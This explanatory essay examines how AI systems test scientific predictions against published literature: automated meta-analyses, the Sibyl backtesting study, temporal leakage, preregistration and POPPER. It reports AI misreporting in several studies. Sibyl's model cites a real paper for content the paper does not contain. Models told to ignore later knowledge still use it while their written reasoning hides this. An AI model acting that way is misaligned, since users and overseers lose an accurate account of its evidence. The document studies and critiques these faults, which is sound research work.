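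A single significant trial is enough to refute the prediction in the second column, so more studies do help to test it. Small trials protect this prediction from refutation only while there are few of them. With a power of 18%, three trials of a drug that works have a 55% chance of producing no significant result, but with 20 trials the chance falls to about 2%.

### Search tools that show a tally

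Some AI search tools have vote counting built in. Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, has a display called the Consensus Meter. When a user asks a yes-or-no question, a language model labels the top search results with answers such as "yes", "no" and "possibly", and the display shows the percentage of results with each label.

Such a display can help a user quickly see that papers disagree, and the user can open the papers behind each label. But the percentages don't measure how strong the evidence is. If all 20 music studies were published, the question "Does background music affect reading comprehension?" would get 80% "no" if the labels followed statistical significance, but about 85% "yes" if they followed the direction of the results. For the 77 published antidepressant trials, labels taken from the papers' conclusions would give 87% "yes", although the FDA had judged only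 half of all the trials positive.

McKenzie and Brennan warn about this kind of labelling in human reviews. In one review of training for clinicians, the reviewers sorted results into "beneficial", "no effect" and "detrimental". They relied on statistical significance where a study reported it and otherwise counted any change above 10% as an effect. McKenzie and Brennan write that such detailed rules can give "a veneer of legitimacy" to a method that performs poorly. A language model that decides case by case whether a paper counts as a "yes" may not even apply the same rule each time.

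McKenzie and Brennan point out that reviewers count votes, perhaps unintentionally, when they write "most studies found" or "3 of 10 studies showed improvement". Readers often can't tell what counted as an improvement. AI summaries often use the same phrases, so a user should ask what the studies measured and how precisely before accepting the majority result.

### Can AI do the meta-analysis instead?

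An assistant that pooled effect sizes would avoid the worst errors of vote counting. It would have to find the studies, decide which ones qualify, extract the right numbers and calculate the average. An ordinary program can do the calculation, but tests from 2026 show that AI systems still make many mistakes in the earlier steps.

#### Choosing the studies

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test from 422 published meta-analyses and evaluated AI systems on 86 of them. Each system received the research question and searched a shared collection of 140,585 articles. It then wrote a report listing the studies it had included and stating a conclusion.

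The best search method placed 91.7% of the articles that the human reviewers had used among its top 200 results, but the final reports listed at most 51.2% of them. Better searching alone didn't solve this, as even when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the correct articles, its reports listed just 48.0%.

The systems may have used some articles without listing them, and the simplest systems read only titles and abstracts. But one system recorded a decision on every article it considered, and it accepted only 49% of the correct articles it had found. A sweep can therefore lose about half of its evidence even after a nearly complete search, and the search log would not show this.

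The researchers also compared the direction of each report's conclusion with that of the published review, using the labels "positive", "negative" and "mixed". The two matched in 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the system and search method. Because "mixed" covers both null results and conflicting ones, a system that reported "studies disagree" when the reviewers had found no effect would count as a match. The test therefore can't show how well AI handles predictions of no effect. It also compares written conclusions, not pooled effect sizes.

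#### A null result that became positive

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does carry out the pooling. Language-model agents plan the review, search for papers, check whether they qualify and extract the numbers. Ordinary code then computes the effect sizes and the average. A full run took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

The researchers asked whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people or other control messages. They compared the output with a recent meta-analysis by human experts. Both used Hedges' g, a difference in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size:

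| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes pooled | 12 | 20 |
| Average effect (g) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| p-value | 0.530 | below 0.001 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as strong agreement because the two averages differ by less than 0.20, a limit that earlier researchers had used for reanalyses. That limit is too wide for this question, because with a human estimate of 0.020, any result between −0.18 and 0.22 would have counted as strong agreement. A user who had predicted no difference would have kept the prediction after reading the human meta-analysis and rejected it after reading the automated one.

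The automated result isn't necessarily worse than the human one. Their confidence intervals overlap, and the human result doesn't prove that there is no difference. AutoSynthesis found a study published after the human search had ended and a preprint that the human search hadn't covered. It missed two of the seven human-selected studies, one because its search didn't find it and one because it couldn't get the full text. It also mistakenly included a study that measured which messages people preferred, not persuasion. When the researchers removed studies one at a time, the average stayed between 0.13 and 0.16, so that mistake probably doesn't explain why the two results differ.

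The system judged 19 papers eligible but pooled results from only eight, because the others lacked numbers it could extract or convert. Authors may give full statistics for a significant result and write only "no significant difference" for the rest. If that happened here, the exclusions would have biased the pooled result towards showing an effect. McKenzie and Brennan note that incomplete reporting can bias a meta-analysis in this way, and that counting the directions of effects may allow a review to include more of the studies.

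Averages can also hide differences that matter to a prediction. AutoSynthesis found an effect of 0.182 for political messages but −0.018 for health messages, with an interval from −0.153 to 0.116. A prediction of no effect on persuasion might therefore be roughly right for health messages but wrong for political ones. Both meta-analyses found that smaller studies tended to report different effects from larger ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. The system reported this warning but couldn't recover any unpublished studies.

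The paper gives detailed results for only this comparison, so it can't show how often an automated meta-analysis reverses a human conclusion. It does show that a system can produce an average, a confidence interval and a full set of standard charts and still differ from experts on whether there is an effect.

#### The right number for the wrong outcome

A trial may report deaths in hospital, deaths after 90 days and several measures of disability, each for different groups of patients. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to keep such results apart. The system records the study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis for every number, and links the number to its place in the source. Language models interpret the text, while ordinary code does the calculations and checks the sources.

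In a test of data extraction, MetaRigor found 87% of the results that human annotators had recorded, and 85% of the results it extracted were correct. Codex, a general-purpose agent from OpenAI, scored about 85% on both measures, so MetaRigor's specialized design made only a small difference at this stage.

The gap was wider when the systems had to turn the data into a finished report. Across seven reviews, MetaRigor correctly reported 72% of the 2,133 facts in the reference set, compared with 61% for Codex. About 83% of the facts MetaRigor stated were correct, compared with 74% for Codex. These tests began with data extraction, so they don't include mistakes made while searching for studies.

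The other systems' errors show why it isn't enough to check that a number appears in its source. In one review of a procedure that removes blood clots after a stroke, the task was to extract deaths within 90 days. The correct figures for one trial were 68 of 177 patients with the procedure and 71 of 171 without it. An agent called OpenHands instead used deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. Both sets of figures came from the same trial, so a user who searched the article for OpenHands's figures would have found them.

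In another trial from the same review, a system called meta-pipe recorded that 58 treated patients had died or were severely disabled after 90 days, when the correct number was 36. The mistake carried into the statistical calculations and the finished manuscript. The 22 extra bad outcomes made the procedure look less effective than it was, which would favour a prediction that it has no benefit.

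## Scoring predictions against later papers: the Sibyl system

An assistant that tests a prediction against existing papers may have already read them. Backtesting tries to prevent this by separating papers by date. A researcher chooses a cutoff, gives a system only papers from before it, and asks for predictions. The researcher then checks the predictions against papers from after the cutoff, without having to wait years for new results. The method comes from finance, where investors test trading strategies on past prices.

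The test depends on keeping the later papers separate from the ones the system uses to write its predictions. If information from the later papers reaches the system before it finishes, which is called leakage, it may get a prediction right by recalling the result.

### From 14,400 papers to 60 predictions

Rangelov, in *Sibyl*, backtested a system that reads papers about X-ray binaries, pairs of stars in which a neutron star or black hole pulls matter from its companion and gives off X-rays. The preliminary results appeared in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Sibyl uses two of Anthropic's models, the cheaper Claude Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet:

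1. A program collected 14,400 refereed papers from before and after a 2014 cutoff, with the full text of about 8,800.
2. Haiku scored the abstracts for relevance.
3. Sonnet extracted more than 11,000 claims, each with a word-for-word quotation.
4. Sonnet turned claims from the earlier papers into a knowledge base of 38 articles, which a person had to approve.
5. Sonnet looked for gaps in the knowledge base and wrote 60 predictions. Each came with a physical explanation and a result that would refute it, and a person reviewed them all.
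6. Sonnet compared the predictions with the later papers and gave each one an outcome.

The mistake that the human reviewers caught most often was a superficial analogy, in which two claims used the same term for different physics.

A prediction counted as confirmed only if a later result went in the predicted direction, the data behind it had been unavailable before the cutoff, and the paper reporting it was independent of the prediction. One confirmed prediction, supported by papers from 2021 and 2024, was that neutron stars with stronger magnetic fields are fainter at radio wavelengths.

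### Three success rates from the same results

| Outcome | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 11 |
| Refuted or weakened | 4 |
| Partially testable | 22 |
| Untested | 23 |

Rangelov reports a success rate of 18% (11 of 60 predictions). The rate is 73% (11 of 15) counting only the predictions that later papers confirmed or refuted, and 30% (11 of 37) when the partially testable ones are included.

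Untested predictions count as failures in the 18% figure, so the same system would score worse in a field where research moves more slowly. The 73% figure excludes three-quarters of the predictions, so it represents the whole set only if the decided ones are typical. They may not be, because astronomers are more likely to test relationships they expect to find, and null results are often harder to publish.

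Even 73% is weak evidence that Sibyl predicts better than chance, because only 15 predictions were decided. A coin toss would get the direction of an effect right about half the time, and 15 independent tosses would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time. This comparison is crude, because some of Sibyl's predictions were more specific than a direction, and the rule for "confirmed" had other conditions.

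Rangelov describes the 23 untested predictions as research directions that the field implied but never pursued, and calls Sibyl a systematic gap-finder. The claim that nobody pursued them is itself an absence prediction, and it depends on the recall of Sibyl's search. Sibyl had no full text for about 39% of its papers, so it could miss a test that those papers' abstracts didn't mention.

Astronomers may also have left a real gap for a good reason, such as lacking a suitable telescope or finding the idea implausible. If confirmed predictions count as evidence that the method works and untested ones count as discovered gaps, only four of the 60 outcomes count against the system.

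### What the audit removed

After the system was running, Rangelov added an audit in which Sonnet checked 4,921 extracted claims against their papers and verified 62% of them. The most common problem, at 24%, was a claim about the wrong population of objects, mostly because the search had let in papers on other subjects. None of the confirmed predictions used claims from those papers.

Two other faults did affect the confirmed predictions. In four of the 11, papers from after the cutoff appeared in sections meant for earlier work. The other fault was a citation to a real paper for something the paper did not contain. The checks on quotations missed it, and it was found only because two predictions attributed conflicting content to the same paper. Comparing predictions in this way can't catch a fabrication about a paper that only one prediction cites.

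| Predictions removed from the successes | Confirmed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 60 | 18% |
| The one with the fabricated citation | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| All those affected by later papers | 7 | 56 | 12.5% |

Rangelov calls the drop to 12.5% modest and concludes that the rate is not fragile. But the strictest filter removes more than a third of the confirmations, leaving seven among 11 decided predictions. Tossing a coin for each of the 11 would give at least seven confirmations about 27% of the time.

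Rangelov also tested one prediction directly against measurements, so this result didn't depend on how a model read a paper. Sibyl had predicted that the gap between a neutron star's actual and expected rotation periods would rise with an indicator of its magnetic field. Across 19 systems, the correlation was 0.556 (p = 0.013). When the calculation left out an empirical scaling law, the correlation fell to 0.397 (p = 0.092).

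Both results go in the predicted direction, but only one is statistically significant. Rangelov gives 0.605 as the smallest correlation that a sample of 19 could reliably detect. If the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of that size would have only about a 40% chance of producing a significant result. The measurements came from a 2019 paper, so they may also have been in Sonnet's training data.

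### What the model already knew

The abstract of *Sibyl* says the confirming papers were ones "the system never observed". This may be true of the files Sibyl used to write its predictions, apart from the leaks the audit found, but it isn't true of Sonnet, whose training data includes years of astronomy from after 2014. Rangelov points out that two X-ray telescopes, NICER and eROSITA, and the first observing run of the gravitational-wave detector LIGO all came after the cutoff. Sonnet could still have learned about their results in training, and the people reviewing the predictions could have known about them too.

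Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on events from their training period than on events after it, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after the cutoff, so a user reading it would have seen little sign of leakage.

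To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training had ended earlier, did worse, at 0.204. The two had similar scores on questions that were resolved after both models' training had ended.

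Even a faint memory can raise a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull on the forecast towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The pull multiplies the forecast's distance from the outcome by 1 − *w* and its squared error by (1 − *w*)². Suppose an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event that later happens, for a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36. A model that moves halfway from that forecast to the outcome forecasts 70%, and its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Moving halfway therefore gives 75% of the reduction in squared error that perfect recall would give.

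A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model may rely on recognising a case. The model had to pick the correct reinterpretation of a scientific finding from two candidates. It chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the prompt used the real names and in 48% when the prompt used replacements. But accuracy also fell on two invented cases, which the model could hardly have remembered, so the names probably helped in other ways as well.

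It is less clear how much leakage helps with narrow scientific results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. On advances from after their training, no model got more than 53% right, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models did about as well on earlier advances, so training on a period's papers doesn't guarantee that a model can use them. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, and current models may do better.

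Later information can also enter through a search engine. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave models date-filtered web search on questions resolved after the models' training. Claims from after the cutoff still accounted for 17% to 19% of the influence on the models' forecasts. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) traces such leaks to causes including unreliable dates and pages updated after publication.

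In Sibyl, Sonnet both wrote the predictions and decided whether they were confirmed, so it could have counted an ambiguous result as a confirmation. A separate scorer would reduce this risk. Rangelov also didn't run a baseline of random predictions, so we don't know how many of the 11 confirmations a much simpler system would have got.

Rangelov has since changed the system and planned further tests, which answer some of these objections:

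| Objection | Rangelov's response | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers appeared among the earlier ones | A table of cutoff dates, and a check for papers that restate other work | Sonnet still knows later results from training |
| A prediction cited fabricated content | A mandatory comparison of predictions that cite the same paper | Fabrications about papers cited only once |
| A model's scores vary between runs | A calculated "surprise" score, which is identical every time | It measures how much the direction of published claims changed, not whether a prediction was confirmed |
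| There is no baseline | Planned comparisons with random pairs of claims and a blinded expert | The results |
| The test covers one field | A second test on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, using results from after 2021 | Sonnet may know many of those results as well |

The calculated score replaced a model whose two runs correlated fairly well overall (0.77) but had only 13% of their top-ten predictions in common.

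### Freezing the questions first

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a stricter protocol, also tested on papers about planetary atmospheres. The protocol scores research questions rather than predictions. Before anyone looks at the later papers, the questions are saved in a file that nobody may edit. A fixed embedding search then finds the eight later papers closest to each question, and GPT-4.1 reads their titles and abstracts.

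GPT-4.1 labels the question as answered, partially addressed, raised by others but still open, or not addressed. It separately labels what happened to the question's premise, and it may cite only the eight papers. Mao counts a refuted premise as a success, because the question was about an accepted claim that turned out to be wrong. In one example, a system asked whether a surprisingly low estimate of water on the planet HD 209458 b came from the atmosphere or from the method of analysis. Three later studies found that the method was responsible.

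Freezing a question stops researchers from rewording it to match later findings. Like registration, it can't prevent bias from a question writer who already knows the later literature. Mao acknowledges this limit for the people who edited some of the questions before the freeze and for GPT-4.1, which also generated questions.

Mao's baselines show why Sibyl needs one. The simplest took random earlier papers and asked, in a fixed form of words, whether their main results would hold up. Each method in this table produced 125 questions, with a cutoff at the end of 2020:

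| Source of the questions | Addressed or raised by later papers | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, fixed wording | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for valuable questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Pairs of conflicting papers, fixed wording | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Pairs of conflicting papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

GPT-4.1's questions were broad enough for almost any later paper to touch on, and its share of answered questions was not reliably higher than the random baseline's. Without the first row for comparison, a reader might mistake its 96% for remarkable foresight. The 11% can't serve as a baseline for Sibyl, because Sibyl's predictions were about a different field and were scored by a different rule. But random predictions would probably have scored above zero there too.

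Mao also tested the scorer by giving it the search results for a different question. The share of questions it counted as addressed or raised by later papers fell from 74% to 20%, but it should have fallen to almost zero. Sibyl's "confirmed" label is stricter, so its error rate may be much lower. But if Sonnet wrongly confirmed one prediction in five, it would confirm about 12 of 60 even if the predictions showed no foresight.

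Human annotators also found the labels difficult. Two people who labelled 90 questions barely agreed beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, while two recent models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60. A researcher who checked one model's scores only against another's would therefore have overestimated their reliability. Mao concludes that the percentages depend heavily on who does the scoring, and that only comparisons made with the same scorer are safe. With each of three different models as scorer, the conflicting-paper questions worded by GPT-4.1 were still answered more often than GPT-4.1's own questions.

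To check for leakage, Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. Mao chose the last cutoff so that the scoring papers came out after GPT-4.1's training. Later papers answered 14.7% of GPT-4.1's own questions for the first three cutoffs and 16.0% for the last. Mao infers that leakage had little effect on these outcomes.

That inference is weaker than it seems, because a model's performance can change with the date even without leakage, for example if the model knows more about recent research. Such changes can hide leakage or look like it. Zhang and Stadie prove that, for forecasts, scores alone can't distinguish these changes from leakage. They also tested five leading models only on questions resolved after the models were trained, which made leakage impossible. Four of the models still did better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that auditors usually interpret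 as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie recommend an outside reference, such as a similar model whose training ended earlier. For a 2014 cutoff, the reference would ideally be a model trained on no later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes this approach with historical text and tests its model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check for knowledge of anything after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie warn that a model with such an old cutoff may be too outdated to stand in for a current one.

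A researcher can also wait for new papers to come out. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 questions to score against papers from 2027 to 2030, and the search for those papers may not begin before 2031. No model that wrote the questions can have trained on the answers. For a quicker test, a researcher could use papers that came out after the model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against relying on the stated training cutoff instead, because a model's knowledge can run a few months past it.

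### Training a model to respect the cutoff

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried to train models to use only information from before a given date. Deleting later facts from a model wouldn't work, because a fact from 2018 is valid evidence for a 2020 cutoff but leakage for a 2015 one.

In TEMPO, a model answers the same question several times, listing dated evidence for each answer. If any answer uses a claim from after the cutoff, the whole group is scored only on leakage. An answer with *n* such claims earns a reward of e^(−*n*/2), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The model earns rewards for accurate predictions only when no answer in the group uses such a claim, so it can't make up for leakage with accuracy.

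The researchers trained two Qwen models to rank stocks, estimate athletes' salaries and predict court rulings. When the models were only told to respect the cutoff date, between 2% and 13% of their claims used information from after it. Training lowered this to between 0.6% and 3.7%. In the stock task, the newer model's rate fell from 12.7% to 2.4%, and its accuracy dropped from 0.690 to 0.630, where 0.5 means no relation to the true ranking.

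Before TEMPO, the same model scored 0.497 on stock results from after its training. The trained model scored 0.630 on events from 2019 and 2020, which it could have read about. Zhang and Stadie take the higher score as evidence of genuine prediction, but hidden memory of those events could also explain the difference. TEMPO counts leakage in the claims a model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later knowledge even when the written reasoning shows no sign of it.

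TEMPO might make a system like Sibyl less likely to cite later papers in its predictions, but those papers could still influence the predictions. The method also requires a model whose weights the user can train further, and Zhang and Stadie did not test it on scientific predictions.

### Predicting a literature the model has read

Sibyl was at least designed to keep later papers out of its predictions, but an assistant that makes a prediction and then checks it with a literature search usually has no cutoff date.

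Suppose an assistant makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about what published studies found. If it remembers 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40 at random, it will get about 80 right without any skill at prediction. Its 80% score would then be weak evidence of how well it would predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, which is where a scientist would most want to use it.

The individual confirmations are also weaker evidence than they appear. If an assistant learned from journal articles that an antidepressant works, predicts that trials will show a benefit, and then finds the same articles, it has used the same evidence twice. Unpublished trials that found no benefit are missing from both its training data and its search results.

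When an assistant wrongly predicts that nobody has studied something, its search will also tend to miss the papers that prove it wrong. The assistant is most likely to make such a prediction when it remembers no study on the subject. A paper can be missing from its memory because it is obscure, uses unfamiliar terms or sits behind a paywall, and each of these also makes the paper harder to find.

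## Designs that let a prediction fail

A prediction has a real chance to fail when someone chooses the test before seeing the evidence and reports the result whatever it is. Comparisons of registered and ordinary studies in psychology suggest that reporting the result regardless of outcome may matter more than choosing the test in advance.

### Journals that accept a study before its results

When a journal accepts the plan for a Registered Report, it promises to publish the findings whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

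*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles, checking whether each article's results supported its first hypothesis. As mentioned earlier, the results did so in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% rate of supported hypotheses can hardly be representative of the tests that psychologists run. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need an average statistical power of 96% to reach that rate, and psychology studies often have low power.

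The gap may have causes other than selective reporting. Some Registered Reports are direct replications of earlier experiments, but excluding these raised the format's share of positive results only to 50%, according to the study's preprint. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a null result or have a riskier hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues did not test how much the format itself reduces bias.

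Preregistering a study without a journal's promise to publish it seems to have less effect than a Registered Report. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a lower share of positive results or smaller effects among the preregistered studies. Two earlier comparisons found a lower share of positive results among preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but their preregistered groups included Registered Reports.

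The preregistered studies in the matched sample also tended to have more participants. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives. The result doesn't show that preregistration is useless, but it gives little reason to trust a verdict just because someone recorded a plan. A user who registers a literature sweep should also commit to reporting the verdict, even if it is unwelcome.

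### Registering an experiment on a model

Researchers can easily repeat experiments on AI models until they get the answer they want. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions, varying choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, others showed none, and others showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a check on the result.

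Vaccaro proposes a registration form for such experiments. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limit on retries and the rules for excluding answers. If a model searches documents, they also record the collection and how the system filters and ranks results. If another model scores the answers, they fix its version and prompt too. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a prompt chosen from 15 may have been chosen for producing the expected result. The simulation shows why the form is needed, but not how well it works.

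*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) has researchers develop an analysis on current models, register it, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that they can't tune their prompts to that model in advance.

They tested this with two tasks that had known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI, and presumably none were by AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some of which nudged the model towards a false finding. They counted a combination as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

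In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the food task. In the registered part of the study, only one of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model still worked on the new one, Grok 4.20.

The 53% threshold is low, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Around a quarter of all usable results in the food task reached it. A combination that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination. The protocol therefore seems to have removed the advantage of searching for a good prompt, but a researcher could still succeed by luck. Making that less likely would require a stricter threshold.

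Waiting for a newer model doesn't give the same protection without a registered plan. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one combination, so a researcher free to search would have found it. The median wait was only about ten days over the period studied. In a literature sweep, the method could stop a user from tuning queries to one model, but the new model would search the same papers as the old one and might have been trained on more of them.

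### How POPPER combines several tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system of AI agents that tests hypotheses on existing datasets. POPPER tries to refute the corresponding null, such as "this gene does not affect that protein", rather than the hypothesis a user enters. This gives a no-effect prediction a chance to fail.

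1. One agent works out something that should be true of the data if the null is true, such as no correlation between the activity of two genes. It sees the names of the columns but none of the values.
2. A model checks that this consequence really follows from the null and rejects the test if the link is too weak.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value, a score for the evidence against the null, and multiplies it by the scores from earlier tests.
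5. POPPER rejects the null if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false rejections. Otherwise it continues until it has used up its allowance of tests.

The conversion formula is:

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If κ is 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√*p*, so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. When the null is true and the p-values are valid, the average e-value is at most 1. In that case, multiplying e-values is like repeatedly staking all one's money on bets that are fair at best. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. With α set at 0.1, POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and keep its error rate at or below 10%, but a search that stops once supporting papers outnumber opposing ones by three has no such limit on its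 error rate.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to each other. The published totals fit κ = 0.5, with the failed test counted as a p-value of 1:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
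| Genetic variants that affect ZAP70 activity | test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The first test found nothing, which reduced the product but didn't end the process. After the fourth test the product passed 10, so POPPER rejected the null hypothesis and accepted that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2.

The researchers measured false rejections by shuffling columns of data so that the null was true. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and α set at 0.1, POPPER wrongly rejected between 8.2% and 10.3% of these nulls, depending on the dataset. It correctly rejected 58% to 64% of false nulls. When they combined the p-values with Fisher's method instead, the false rejection rate rose to between 17% and 31%.

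The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents choose relevant tests and calculate valid p-values. Without the relevance check, false rejections reached 34% on one dataset. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reached 78%. The most common problems in 128 failed runs were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and tests that could not address the hypothesis effectively (28%). These models are old, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

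POPPER's method doesn't transfer directly to published papers. Its guarantee assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data, but the training data may have included many of the papers in a sweep. Selective publication also makes the p-values invalid. If journals published only significant results, every published p-value would be below 0.05 and every e-value above 2.2. The product of any three e-values would then be above 10, so an assistant would reject the null after three papers whether or not the effect was real.

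### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

When POPPER fails to reject a null, it labels the user's hypothesis "unvalidated", which doesn't mean false. On the interleukin-2 dataset, it failed to reject 92% of true nulls, but also 42% of false ones. If a no-effect prediction had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, POPPER's failure to reject it would raise that chance to only about 69%.

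An equivalence test, like the one Bao and colleagues used, can support a no-effect prediction directly. The researcher first has to choose the smallest effect that would matter. For music and reading, a student might choose 0.2 standard deviations, or 2 points on the comprehension test from the earlier example. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of 0.2 or more and one to rule out an effect of −0.2 or less. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

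This table uses invented estimates. The first three pool 20 studies with 25 people per group, and negative numbers mean worse comprehension with music.

| Evidence | Estimate | 90% interval | Verdict on "no effect that matters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 studies | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 | supported |
| 20 studies | −0.35 | −0.45 to −0.25 | refuted |
| 20 studies | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.02 | undecided |
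| 1 study | 0.03 | −0.44 to 0.50 | undecided |

In the third row, music probably reduces comprehension, but the effect may be too small to matter. The last row has the same estimate as the first but a much wider interval, so that single study can't rule out a loss or gain of 0.4. A study would need at least 136 people per group to pass this test, even if it measured a difference of exactly zero. It would need about 430 per group to have an 80% chance of passing when music truly has no effect.

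The choice of limit can determine the conclusion, so the student has to record and justify it before seeing any results. With a limit of 1 standard deviation, even the single study in the last row would "confirm" the prediction. A limit of 0.2 would also distinguish the two meta-analyses of persuasive messages described earlier, because only the human result rules out effects that large.

Some researchers use a Bayes factor instead, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it can favour the null. The blog Replication Index warns that it can also favour a null that is false, depending on what the researcher assumes about the alternative. Suppose the 20 music studies give an estimate of −0.12. If the researcher assumes effects of around 1 standard deviation under the alternative, the data favour "exactly zero" by about 2.6 to 1. If the researcher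 assumes effects of around 0.2, they favour an effect by about 1.5 to 1. The researcher therefore needs to register this assumption, as with the limit in an equivalence test.

### Asking agents to break a claim

Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard for claims that come from AI analysis without new experiments. Under this standard, a result is incomplete until it comes with the best available attempts to refute it. The agent that produced an analysis would also propose other explanations and run checks that the conclusion should fail if it came from, for example, a biased sample or an arbitrary choice of method. Journals would require a package that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

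They base their argument on a comparison with programming. A coding agent can run its program, see it fail and correct it, so repeated attempts tend to remove errors. An agent that reanalyses the same dataset gets no such feedback, so each attempt can add another plausible explanation, and only a new experiment can rule out many of these.

The obvious objection is that extra checks take time and money, and researchers under pressure to publish often skip them. Fa and Culjak reply that an agent that can produce analyses at almost no cost can produce refutation attempts just as cheaply. This answers the objection only for computing, because somebody still has to judge whether each refutation is sound, and new experiments remain expensive.

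A search for refutations also has no natural end, and an agent that keeps going will eventually "refute" almost anything. If a claim is true and an agent runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. The standard therefore needs a limit on the number of checks and a rule for combining their results. Fa and Culjak don't specify either, though POPPER has both.

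Their own experiment on vitamin D and depression supports their claim that agents can produce conflicting analyses, but they did not test the standard itself. The experiment also illustrates how an agent told to refute a prediction can misuse its freedom as easily as one told to confirm it. In the prompt for the agent assigned to find no association, they suggested ignoring the survey's sampling design and adjusting for little more than age and sex, and they told it to try another defensible analysis if a correlation appeared. In Xiao and Yu's study, the instruction to seek counter-evidence made one model less accurate.

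One alternative is to give each theory an advocate and let none of them choose the test alone. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, did this with three theories of how people categorize things. Agents representing the theories proposed experiments, and the system ran the one it estimated would be most informative about which theory was right. It recorded each theory's predictions before generating the results.

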